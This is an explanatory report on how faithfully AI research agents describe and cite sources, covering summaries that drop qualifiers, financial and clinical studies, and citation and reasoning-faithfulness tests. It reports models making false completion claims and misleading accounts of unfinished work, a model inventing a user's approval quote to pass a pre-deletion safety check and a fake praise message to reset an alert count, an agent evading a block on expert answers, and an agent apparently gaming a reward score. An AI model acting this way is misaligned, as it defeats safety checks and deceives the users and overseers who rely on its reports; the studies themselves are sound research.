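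Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one model probed Mythos 5.1 and a judge model scored its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than its predecessors and less often invented or misrepresented files, tool outputs and user messages. It scored about the same as they did on leaving out important facts and not disclosing its own lazy work. If that pattern holds elsewhere, explicit false claims may become rarer while omissions remain as common. Anthropic warns that the sessions include few very long tasks and few with several agents, where a false report of reading is hardest to notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

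While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found the model inventing messages from people. In one case, a safety check required a user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model satisfied it with a quotation that the user had never written. In another, the model was counting alerts that had gone without a human response. It reported that a user had told it "well done Claude!", though no such message existed, and reset the count. Anthropic found behaviour of these kinds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

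According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed such false claims by its older model o3 about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. A grader that sees only the final report can't distinguish a full review from a convincing description of one, and may give a lower score to an agent that admits a gap. OpenAI reports that it reduced such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Those tasks were possible but tedious, and a model trained to admit failure on impossible tasks might not do so when it leaves a tedious one unfinished. Smyth and colleagues didn't test how training affects this behaviour.

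## How partial fidelity changes conclusions

Even when an agent describes its sources mostly correctly, the remaining errors can change what a reader concludes. Suppose two readers use the invented falls trial to judge whether the drug would make a worthwhile difference to older people over a year. A careful reader of the source treats the trial as weak evidence because it lasted only 12 weeks, the drug's maker funded it, and its interval reaches down to 2%. Someone who reads only "Falls dropped 18% on the drug" will probably treat it as much stronger evidence.

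Probability theory can show how far apart these two readers end up. Evidence favours a hypothesis by 1.5 to 1 if it is 1.5 times as likely to appear when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. A reader combines it with earlier beliefs by multiplying:

> odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

Suppose the full source favours the hypothesis by 1.5 to 1, but its description reads like evidence of 6 to 1. Both readers start at even odds, then read about two more independent trials, equally weak and equally overstated. The table shows how probable each reader now thinks the hypothesis is.

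| Trials | Reader of the full sources | Reader of the descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 86% |
| 2 | 69% | 97% |
| 3 | 77% | 99.5% |

After one trial, the second reader is too optimistic but still has doubts. After three, that reader puts the chance of being wrong at about 1 in 200, when it is nearly 1 in 4 given the evidence.

Reading more sources, which usually protects people from a single bad one, makes things worse here because every description errs in the same direction. If one description overstated its trial fourfold and another understated its trial fourfold, the errors would cancel, and the reader would reach the correct 69% after two trials. But models that summarise academic abstracts strengthen claims much more often than they weaken them, so a reader can't count on the errors cancelling.

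A wrong attribution can have a similar effect even if the agent overstates nothing. If an agent attributes the falls trial to both the trial's own report and a review of exercise classes, the reader may count one trial as two and arrive at 69% instead of 60%.

### A reader who knows the agent's habits

A reader who knows that an agent overstates its sources can discount its reports. This prevents overconfidence, but it can't recover information lost in the agent's descriptions.

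Suppose that a source supports a hypothesis with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Reading the source and finding support is then worth 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The agent reports support for 95% of the sources that give it and, wrongly, for 25% of those that don't. It can therefore report support in two ways:

> chance of a supportive report if the hypothesis is true = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81
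>
> chance of a supportive report if the hypothesis is false = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.39

The report multiplies the odds by 0.81/0.39, or about 2.1. Starting from even odds, a reader who trusts the agent completely would move to 80%, while one who accounts for how often it misdescribes sources would move only to about 68%. Two such reports on separate sources provide about as much evidence as reading one source directly.

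This agent's reports of no support are more informative than its reports of support. Because it rarely misses support that exists, a report of no support counts about 3.2 to 1 against the hypothesis, compared with 4 to 1 for the source itself.

By the same arithmetic, reducing false reports of support helps more than reducing missed support. If the agent never missed real support, its supportive reports would still be worth only 2.1 to 1. Cutting its false reports of support from 25% to 5% would raise their value to about 3.3 to 1.

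Few readers know these rates, which vary with the model, the kind of document and whether the source contradicts the answer the model would give without it. A reader who trusted everything an agent writes equally would therefore trust some of it too little and some too much.

### Investment decisions from shortened documents

These examples assume how strongly a reader responds to a missing qualifier. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this response directly by giving the same reader a document and its summary. They used language models as readers and took the documents from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies. The documents included 300 sections of quarterly filings in which management discusses results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors.

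A model first compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. A second model, the decision model, then read either the document or the bullets and estimated the probability of three outcomes for the company's shares over the next quarter:

- bearish, a return below −5%
- neutral, a return between −5% and 5%
- bullish, a return above 5%

The instructions told the decision model to use only the text in front of it. The researchers averaged three readings of each text and took the most probable outcome as the decision. A decision flip occurs when the summary leads to a different decision from the document:

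> flip rate = documents whose decision changes / all documents

The flip rate does not count changes in belief that leave the same outcome most probable, so the researchers also calculated the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities, and it runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). The figures below are invented to show how the two measures differ.

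| Text | Bearish | Neutral | Bullish | Distance from the filing | Flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filing | 20% | 50% | 30% | – | – |
| First summary | 20% | 45% | 35% | 0.05 | No |
| Second summary | 10% | 35% | 55% | 0.25 | Yes |

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so some decisions would change even without a summary. When the decision models reread the original filings, 7.0% of decisions flipped, compared with 31.5% when they read summaries by GPT-5.4-mini instead. For the investor calls, the rates were 5.7% and 24.9%. The average distance roughly tripled in both cases, from 0.050 to 0.153 for filings.

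The 7.0% is an average over two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The reported spread implies about 3% for one and 11% for the other. Both models changed their decisions far more often after reading a summary (33.0% for Gemini and 29.9% for Claude), so instability in the models' decisions can't explain the result.

Lee and colleagues also found that, of the four summarisers they tested, some made companies look better than their documents did, while others made them look worse. On average, any two of the four led to different decisions for about a quarter of the documents. An investor who uses one model to summarise every company may therefore make the same kind of error throughout a portfolio.

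### What the summaries left out

To find out why decisions changed, Lee and colleagues had a language model split the filings into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts are mostly qualifiers, such as a comparison with last year or a one-off cause. The third group is boilerplate.

Qualifiers made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. At those rates, a summary of 20 facts would have about two qualifiers, rather than the five it would have if it kept the filing's proportions. The investor calls were shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

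A summary that leaves out qualifications can change a decision, as one call from the defence company Lockheed Martin shows. Management said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, was fluid and impossible to quantify yet, and that it couldn't rule out further charges on some older programmes. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and omitted the warning about charges. Another kept both qualifications. Gemini's decision was neutral when it read the full call or the second summary, but bullish when it read the first.

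To test whether the loss of qualifiers caused the different decisions, the researchers took summaries that had changed a decision, restored the omitted qualifiers, and gave the revised summaries to the decision model. In other versions, they instead added the same number of boilerplate facts or randomly chosen facts from the same document.

| Facts added | Filings: flips reversed | Investor calls: flips reversed |
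| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualifiers | 37% | 33% |
| Boilerplate or random facts | 16% to 19% | 19% to 27% |

Some flipped decisions reverse no matter what the researchers add, either because the extra text happens to help or because the decision was close. For filings, restoring the qualifiers reversed about twice as many flips as adding the other facts did, which is good evidence that the missing qualifiers caused some of the flips. The evidence for calls is weaker. Even with the qualifiers restored, 63% of the flipped decisions on filings stayed flipped, so the choice and balance of headline facts probably matter too.

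Summaries lose qualifiers in other fields too. When three models summarised clinical text in *Possible or Definite?* (2026), they kept only 50% to 55% of the findings the researchers tracked, and often dropped the expressed uncertainty as well. The study didn't measure whether this changed anyone's decisions.

### Remedies and their costs

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of writing summaries of about the same length. The table gives the flip rates and the total cost of compressing all 300 filings.

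| Method | Filings | Investor calls | Cost for filings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reread the original | 7.0% | 5.7% | – |
| Ask for the 20 most important facts | 31.5% | 24.9% | $6.69 |
| Summarise the document in chunks | 30.1% | 29.8% | $6.03 |
| Delete the least informative words (LLMLingua) | 49.8% | 59.7% | Not given |
| Ask for facts with their qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% | $8.06 |
| Merge summaries by two models | 25.6% | 21.7% | $9.76 |
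| Choose between two summaries after checking the source | 19.5% | 19.9% | $9.07 |

Methods that delete words did worst. On investor calls, one of them led the decision model to disagree with its earlier decision close to 67% of the time, about the rate expected if it picked one of the three outcomes at random.

Asking for qualifiers removed about a third of the flips on filings. The prompt asked the summariser to keep whatever gives a number its meaning, such as last year's figure or the company's own forecast, and to include caveats only when they would change the interpretation. It also asked the summariser to preserve the direction of the source, and said that another model would use the bullets to make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgement. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the summariser what kind of judgement the bullets were for. That information isn't available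 when an agent summarises a page before anyone knows how it will be used.

In the last method in the table, two different models each summarize the document using the improved request. An agent looks for claims on which the summaries disagree, searches the original document for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them. After at least four checks, it picks the summary that overstates less. It is not allowed to edit either summary, because in early trials its edits tended to make decisions less faithful to the source.

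This method had the lowest flip rates, but most of the gain on filings came from the improved request. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance for both decision models and both kinds of document. On investor calls, checking the source beat a random choice between the two summaries by 3.7 points. The whole procedure costs about three cents per filing, compared with just over two for the plain request, which is cheap if the decision matters at all. It still left nearly three times as many flips as rereading.

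### How far the financial results reach

A summary at 4% of the original length has to leave out nearly everything. An agent that condenses a short abstract into two sentences keeps a much larger share and would probably flip fewer decisions. In the financial study, however, when the researchers varied the limit from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 documents, longer summaries moved the probabilities less, but the flip rate stayed well above the rate for rereading.

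Both decision models were small and inexpensive. A larger model might notice that a bullet lacks a comparison and be more cautious, though it can't infer an omitted warning. Human analysts also know things about a company that the instructions prevented the models from using, so they would depend less on any one document and probably be harder to mislead.

The flip rate also depends on how many outcomes the decision allows. With five outcomes instead of three, Gemini's flip rate for plain summaries of filings rose from 33.0% to 36.0%.

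The most important limit is that nobody knows which decisions were right. A flip means that the summary and the document led to different decisions, and the decision based on the document could be the worse one. A long filing may distract a reader with irrelevant detail, so a good summary might improve the decision and still count as unfaithful.

Lee and colleagues offer some evidence from a commercial product that forecasts share returns for institutional investors. They ranked companies by predicted return and measured how well the ranking matched actual returns in the next quarter. Forecasts from the source-checked summaries matched 8.3% better than those from the original documents and 23.8% better than those from plain summaries. These figures imply that forecasts from plain summaries were about 12.5% worse than those from the originals.

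That result suggests that the plain summaries lost something useful and that careful shortening can help. But the paper gives only relative changes, without the underlying correlations or margins of error, and covers three quarters of data. Share returns are so hard to predict that differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Purchases after a changed review

Experiments on people are rarer. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the later version of their framing study, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) added a test of whether a change in tone affects what people buy. Seventy people read about products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, either in the original neutral or negative reviews or in AI summaries that had wrongly made those reviews positive. They said they would buy the product about 84% of the time after reading a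 summary and 52% of the time after reading an original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

The effect is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The published test statistic implies roughly 660 choices, or about nine per person, and the test treats them all as independent. Choices by the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than the tiny p-value suggests, but the 32-point gap would probably still be significant in a test that accounted for this.

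The false tone may not have caused the whole gap. Summaries are also shorter and tidier than customer reviews, and that alone could make a product more appealing. A third group reading summaries that kept the original tone would have separated the two effects.

The result also applies only to summaries that made a review more positive, and the researchers picked extreme examples. In the earlier version of the study, about 4% of summaries made the review more positive, and the more common change, from positive to neutral, might discourage purchases. If 4% of summaries raise purchases by 32 points and the rest have no effect, the average rise is 1.3 points. During peer review, Alessa and colleagues acknowledged that they don't know how the effect varies with the amount of change.

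Published descriptions of this experiment omit some of these qualifiers. The published paper's abstract reports that people are "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading an AI summary instead of the original review. Going from 52% to 84% is a rise of 32 percentage points, or about 62%. The abstract also doesn't mention that the experiment used only summaries with a wrongly positive tone. The university's announcement, UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, opens with the same general claim and explains the choice of examples several paragraphs later. A reader who stops at the first sentence will think AI summaries in general have this effect.

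Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that researchers found AI summaries of historical events subtly shifted readers' social and political opinions even when the facts were correct. Checking each sentence against its source would not detect this influence.

### Whether links and explanations protect readers

Agents usually present their conclusions with an explanation and links, which should help readers catch mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some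 answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with unexplained wrong answers more often than with unexplained right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

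Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 78.2% to 82.8%, which could be chance by itself, but agreement rose in all four comparisons. Links were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points.

An agent's research report normally has both an explanation and links, and that combination barely helped people reject wrong answers. They accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers, almost as many as when they had neither. They were also more confident in their final answers, at 5.61 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.92.

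Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, most people who clicked still gave the wrong answer, but they were right more often than those who had links and didn't click (37.0% compared with 24.2%). People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

The links in this test were more reliable than those a reader would find in real use. They led to real, relevant pages that were generally accurate, so anyone who read the pages had a good chance of discovering that Theta was wrong. The citation audits described earlier found that many of the pages research agents cite don't support the claim beside them. A reader who follows such a link may find nothing that confirms or contradicts the claim.

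Links can also make people trust an answer without good reason. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations reported less trust. The two studies measured different things, since a person can report more trust without being more likely to accept a wrong answer, but both suggest that links mainly protect readers who open them.

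Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil supported a "yes" answer but gave the country about 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is roughly half. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Similarly, if an agent exaggerated a source's conclusion, readers would be more likely to notice if it also reported the source's real figures than if it left them out.

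### Conclusions from many studies

The financial study and the experiments on people tested what a reader concludes from a single text or answer. Research agents also have to combine many sources, some of which disagree. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts assess all the relevant studies of a medical question and write a conclusion. Its benchmark, SciConBench, contains 9,214 questions, and the main test used 268 whose reviews appeared after the models' training data ended.

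The agents searched the web and wrote a paragraph answering each question. To stop them from copying the experts, software removed Cochrane's pages and anything published after the review from their search results. The filter was necessary because agents looked for the experts' answers even when instructed not to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro retrieved one review through another database using an identification number it had memorised.

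A judge model then compared the two conclusions fact by fact. What the researchers call recall is a coverage score, with the experts' facts as the list. The precision score adds a penalty for contradictions to the usual support score:

> precision = share of facts the review supports × (1 − share it contradicts)

If the review supports six of an agent's ten facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. The overall score, F1, is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low.

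| System | Access to the Cochrane review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | Blocked | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | Allowed | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 |
| Google AI Overview | Allowed | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 |
| OpenEvidence | Allowed | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 |

OpenAI's o3-deep-research did best in the main test with the reviews blocked. Jung and colleagues later tried newer models, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 under the same conditions. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, did better than Google's AI Overviews, but 50.8% of its conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, compared with 56.3% for AI Overviews. Both services could have found the expert answer on the web.

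These scores somewhat understate the agents' performance. A true and relevant fact counts against precision if the Cochrane review doesn't mention it. Experts also disagreed about the labels fairly often, with a kappa of 0.519 for precision, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Even a few facts wrongly marked as contradictions would inflate the share of conclusions that seem to contain one.

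The experts' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers, so high scores are possible. But no human could exactly reproduce another team's wording and selection of facts. A fairer comparison would have a second group of experts answer the same questions, and nobody has done this.

Jung and colleagues also read 20 records of agents at work to see where the conclusions went wrong. In 18 of them, the agent made mistakes when combining what it had found. Some agents presented "very uncertain" evidence as more definite, and some gave effect sizes that appeared in none of the pages they had retrieved. Only 6 of the 20 records showed problems with finding or choosing sources, so better search alone would leave most of these errors in place.

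Some of the errors may have come from the summaries the agents read. When an agent opened a web page, the test software gave it a summary by GPT-5 mini instead of the page itself. If that summary left out an interval or a warning about weak evidence, the agent couldn't have weighed the study correctly. The researchers didn't compare agents that read summaries with agents that read full pages, so the share of errors caused by the summaries is unknown.

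### When an error does no harm

Many errors do not change the conclusion. In the financial study, about two-thirds of decisions on filings stayed the same after plain compression to 4% of the original length.

An error is harmless to a conclusion if it doesn't change how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion. If an agent reports "about 400" adults instead of 412, the falls trial still favours the drug by 1.5 to 1. The same is true if the agent gets the journal's name wrong, although that makes the trial harder to find.

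An overstatement that changes the strength of the evidence may still be too small to matter, given what else the reader knows. If other studies already favour the drug by 50 to 1, adding the trial at its true strength gives a 98.7% probability that the drug works, and adding the overstated version gives 99.7%. Few decisions depend on that difference. An error also doesn't matter if the reader would have reached the same conclusion without the source, as when an agent cites a page for something it already knew.

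How much accuracy a reader needs also depends on the decision. Starting from even odds, a reader would reach a probability of 60% from an accurate description of the falls trial and 86% from the overstated one. A patient who would take the drug at anything above 50% takes it either way, and one who requires 90% declines it either way. The overstatement changes the decision only for someone whose threshold lies between 60% and 86%. A slight exaggeration can therefore do more harm than a gross one if the decision it informs is closer.

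An error that is harmless today can do damage later if the reader keeps the mistaken probability. Suppose the patient with the 50% threshold starts taking the drug, and a better trial then counts against it by 4 to 1. If the patient had read the original source, their probability would fall from 60% to 27% and they would stop taking the drug. After reading the overstated description, they would go from 86% to 60%, which is still above the threshold, and keep taking it.

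## What an agent's stated reasons show about its reasoning

An agent usually gives reasons for its conclusions, and many of those reasons are descriptions of sources. Suppose an agent that has read the invented falls trial tells a user, "The trial found an 18% drop in falls, so your mother should take the drug." The user will probably take this both as a justification of the advice and as an account of how the agent arrived at it. That inference has four premises, in which S is the source, X is the finding and Y is the conclusion:

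1. Statement: the agent says that S states X.
2. Accuracy: S does state X.
3. Reliance: the agent concluded Y because of X.
4. Warrant: X supports Y.

From these four premises, the user infers that Y is well founded and that they know why the agent believes it. The table shows how each inference is affected when only one premise is false.

| Premise that fails | Is Y well founded? | Does the user know why the agent believes Y? |
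| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement | Perhaps, but the agent hasn't given this reason | No, the user is guessing |
| Accuracy | No, unless what S really states also supports Y | Yes, the agent got S wrong |
| Reliance | Yes | No |
| Warrant | No | Yes, and the reason is a poor one |

Accuracy and warrant determine whether the advice is well founded, and a reader can check both without knowing how the agent works. Reliance affects only whether the explanation is right. The statement premise fails when a reader mistakes the agent's own opinion for a report of the source, which can easily happen when one link follows several sentences. All four premises could hold even if S reported a trial with made-up data, so "well founded" here means only as well founded as S allows.

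Whether the agent relied on the trial still matters to someone who will use the agent again. An agent that recommends the drug because of what it learned in training might also have recommended it after reading a trial that found no benefit. Its advice could be sound this time, but the user couldn't count on it to notice if the next trial found no benefit.

### Accurate descriptions and real reasons

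An accurate description can accompany a conclusion that didn't depend on it, and an inaccurate one can be the real cause of a conclusion.

| | The conclusion depended on the description | The conclusion did not depend on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate description | The reason is true and explains the advice. | The reason is true, but the agent would have given the same advice without it. |
| Inaccurate description | The agent misread the trial and based its advice on the mistake. | The reason is false and didn't produce the advice. |

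An agent can misread a source and still rely on it. If an agent misreads the 18% drop as 81% and recommends the drug because of it, its stated reason is sincere, in that it did produce the advice, but the advice is unfounded. The agent would pass a test of reliance but fail a check against the source. Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, its citation is unfaithful, as is a citation that had no influence on the advice, but the two need different remedies. Correcting the misreading should change this agent's advice, but it would not change the advice of an agent that never relied on the trial.

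*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that seems to have made this kind of mistake. A user asked for the names and prices of chargers made by Anker. The agent typed "Anker chargers" into the search box, but the published log doesn't show it submitting the search. It took the products already on the page for search results, saw no Anker chargers among them, and told the user so. In another run, the agent pressed Enter and found several Anker chargers, priced from $8.99 to $59.99.

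### Citing after the fact

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. They tested for it in Command R+, which Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The model answered real users' questions from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a short phrase for which it had cited a passage, added the phrase to the end of a different passage, and asked again. In one case, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model cited the Nixon passage as well as the two passages it had cited before.

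| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
| --- | --- |
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 12% (116 of 936) |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 57% (273 of 476) |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 55% (290 of 525) |

Citing Nixon's address for Carl Weathers shows that the model sometimes chooses citations by matching words, but not that it ignored the two good passages, which it continued to cite. The added phrase might also have helped the model find the answer. To check this, the researchers gave the model only the altered passage, and it produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it was given only passages it had originally cited. The altered passages were therefore less useful, but the check is noisy, because the model failed to produce the phrase more than half the time even with the passages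 it had originally cited.

Papers about unfaithful citation can also overstate the scope of a finding. The 57% figure is the rate at which one model was misled by one kind of planted text. The paper's abstract generalizes this to "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) extends it to citations in current systems generally.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with stricter rules in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents). For each claim, they copied four words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that claim. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original citation. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia,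 the citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 claims (12.9%). On a fourth set, based on web pages, it moved for 2.9%.

On the question set that both studies used, the rate was 14.0%, far below 57%. The models differ, and a model that may cite several passages can add another without dropping one. Wallat and colleagues also discarded every answer in which the original phrase didn't reappear. Counting those answers as not citing the altered passage would lower their rate from 57% to 39%. For passages taken from unrelated questions, the two studies' rates were close, at 12% and 10.8%.

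Khan and Bhuyan's main improvement was to ask how often the model would have cited the same passage with nothing added. For an uncited passage, that rate is zero, because removing the four added words restores the original text. The comparison matters a great deal for passages the model already cites elsewhere in its answer. The model cited such passages somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited all of them before the change, so the high rate doesn't show that the added words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues say they counted only citations for the planted phrase, so their 55% may not have this problem.

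Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. These agents moved their citations about as often as the original model did, or slightly more often in one case. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so smaller effects remain possible. Khan and Bhuyan gave every agent the same five passages instead of letting it search, which makes the comparison fair but less like ordinary use.

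Neither study directly measures whether a model relied on the passage it cites. A model that answers from memory and then cites the most suitable passage would pass, because a few stray words would not change which passage is most suitable. A model could also take its answer from a passage and still fail because it chooses citations poorly. The rates show how easily matching words can change a citation. The share of ordinary citations that a model adds after writing its answer could be higher or lower than these rates.

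van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a simple question with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them affected its tendency to cite. One document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. Whether the model cited it depended heavily on a signal at the word "Uganda" in the question, which seems to mark that the document mentions Uganda too. The signal at the answer itself was not among the most decisive. Strengthening the components involved restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers.

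This suggests that a model can choose its citations through a process separate from the one that produces its answer. The evidence comes from a small model from 2024, tested mostly on questions about single facts, and a separate citing process could still pick the right document most of the time. Van Dort and Heuss argue that inputs and outputs alone cannot establish whether a model relied on a document. That is true of a single answer, but comparing a model's answers before and after a document is altered can still give some evidence of reliance.

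### Judging the links between text, thought and answer

Many search agents write out their reasoning between searches. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored whether each part of this reasoning follows from the part before it. The table shows results for Search-R1, one of the agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested, on simple questions and on questions that need facts from more than one article. A score of 1 means every link of that type between parts passed.

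| Link | Simple questions | Multi-article questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a thought to the next search | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| From retrieved text to the next thought | 0.685 | 0.564 |
| From the last thought to the answer | 0.808 | 0.774 |

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the links leading to searches and the links leading from retrieved text. For the final link, from the last thought to the answer, a program checked whether the answer appeared word for word in that thought. The choice of method matters because a model trained to detect logical implication scored the same link at 0.583 on the simple questions.

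The link from retrieved text to thought is the weakest, and it is the closest to the reliance premise. But the judge compared only what the agent read with what it wrote, and an agent can use a document without discussing it. Another version of Search-R1, which developers had also rewarded for following a format, often went straight from the retrieved text to its next search. It scored 0.241 on this link for simple questions, yet answered 48.8% of them correctly. A model trained similarly but without a search engine answered 29.7% correctly. Retrieved text must therefore have contributed to many answers, even though the written thoughts rarely showed it.

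The opposite error is also possible, since an agent can write a thought that fits the text perfectly but take its answer from memory. *Beyond Correctness* reports possible evidence of this from using the scores as a training reward. When the reward was applied from the start, the average score for the link from text to thought reached 0.766, compared with 0.697 when the reward was introduced gradually, but accuracy was lower (43.3% against 44.7%). The paper suggests that the agent may have learned to exploit the score. These scores measure how consistent a record is, which is useful to someone who has to follow it, but they can't show what caused the answer.

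### Altering a step of the reasoning

A more direct test is to change the stated reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had an agent based on GPT-4o answer questions step by step, then replaced the first step with a contradictory one and let the agent continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how similar the old and new answers were. Khanzadeh counted nearly identical answers as a violation, meaning that the stated reasoning hadn't determined the answer. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

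In one science question, the altered first step denied that people cause global warming, but the agent's final answer was almost identical to its original one, with a similarity of 0.97. Khanzadeh concludes that the agent already had its answer and added the reasoning to justify it.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The agent rewrote all the later steps, so it could notice and correct the false statement, and Khanzadeh reports that it often did. Such a correction doesn't show that the later reasoning had no effect on the answer. If the agent writes down its correction, the new record may accurately describe how it reached the answer. The test measures how well an answer withstands one false step. The low rate in mathematics fits this reading, since an agent can recall a well-known fact more easily than the result of a calculation.

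The numbers are also hard to trust. The paper mentions 500 questions in one place and 30 audited records in another. The rates by subject can't come from those 30 records, because two of them, 92% and 96%, would together need at least 35. All the results come from one model, released in 2024.

### Altering what the agent has stored

Zhao and colleagues studied agents that keep two kinds of material from earlier tasks to help with new ones: full records of past successes, and condensed notes that state a general lesson. They emptied the records and notes, scrambled them, or replaced them with irrelevant text, then measured how many new tasks the agents completed. They tested four agent designs with a range of models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

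On tasks that required action, changing the full records lowered agents' completion rates much more than changing the condensed notes. In a simulated household with 134 tasks, agents using the open model Qwen3-235B completed 78.4%. They completed 47.8% when some of the records were replaced with unrelated ones, and 77.6%, or one task fewer than the original result, when the notes were replaced with strings of symbols. For agents using GPT-5.2, the completion rate fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps within one set of records, while changes to the notes had small and inconsistent effects.

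One of the four designs stores only condensed notes, and even there, irrelevant advice or symbols usually worked about as well as the real notes, so competition from the full records doesn't explain this. Removing the notes did lower success on web tasks. The agents seemed to benefit from having some text in that position, whatever its content.

Some of these results have innocent explanations. One note advised the agent to look up an exact name or title when search results were ambiguous, which a capable model would do anyway. The "corrupted" version replaced a few words with error codes but left the advice readable, so even an agent that followed the advice would have seemed insensitive to the change. Success rates can also fail to reflect changes in behaviour, because an agent may change its approach and still finish the task. They are also imprecise on small test sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6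 answered 53% of 100 questions correctly with its original notes and 47% to 56% with altered ones, so the alterations may have had a modest effect.

On some questions, the agents relied on neither kind of material. Qwen3-32B answered 62% of one set of multi-article questions with its stored records intact and 63% to 65% with them altered. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model's existing knowledge was enough to answer the questions without the records.

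The condensed notes in this study resemble the notes that subagents send to a main agent, but they contain advice on method, while research notes contain findings. An agent can ignore advice it doesn't need more easily than a finding it has no other way to learn, and the invented claim about the US Space Force reached a final report because agents used each other's notes. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can have a summary in their context without using it, but weak evidence about how often research agents do so.

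### When several reasons are each enough

All tests of this kind have trouble with conclusions that have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the agent read the falls trial, a treatment guideline and a review, and any one of them would have led it to recommend the drug. If an auditor removes any one source and runs the agent again, the advice stays the same. An auditor who tested each source separately would conclude that none of them mattered, even if removing all three would change the advice.

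*The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a definition of attribution under which a citation is valid only if removing the cited passage changes the output. By that rule, all three citations in the example are invalid. The rule suits an auditor who wants to know whether the advice would change without one source, for instance after a journal retracts the trial. But it is a poor test of whether the trial contributed to the advice.

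Removing sources in groups helps, but the number of possible groups grows quickly, reaching 255 for eight sources. The auditor also can't remove what the model learned in training, which acts as an extra source. An agent that would have recommended the drug from memory will still recommend it with every document removed, even if it based its original recommendation on the trial.

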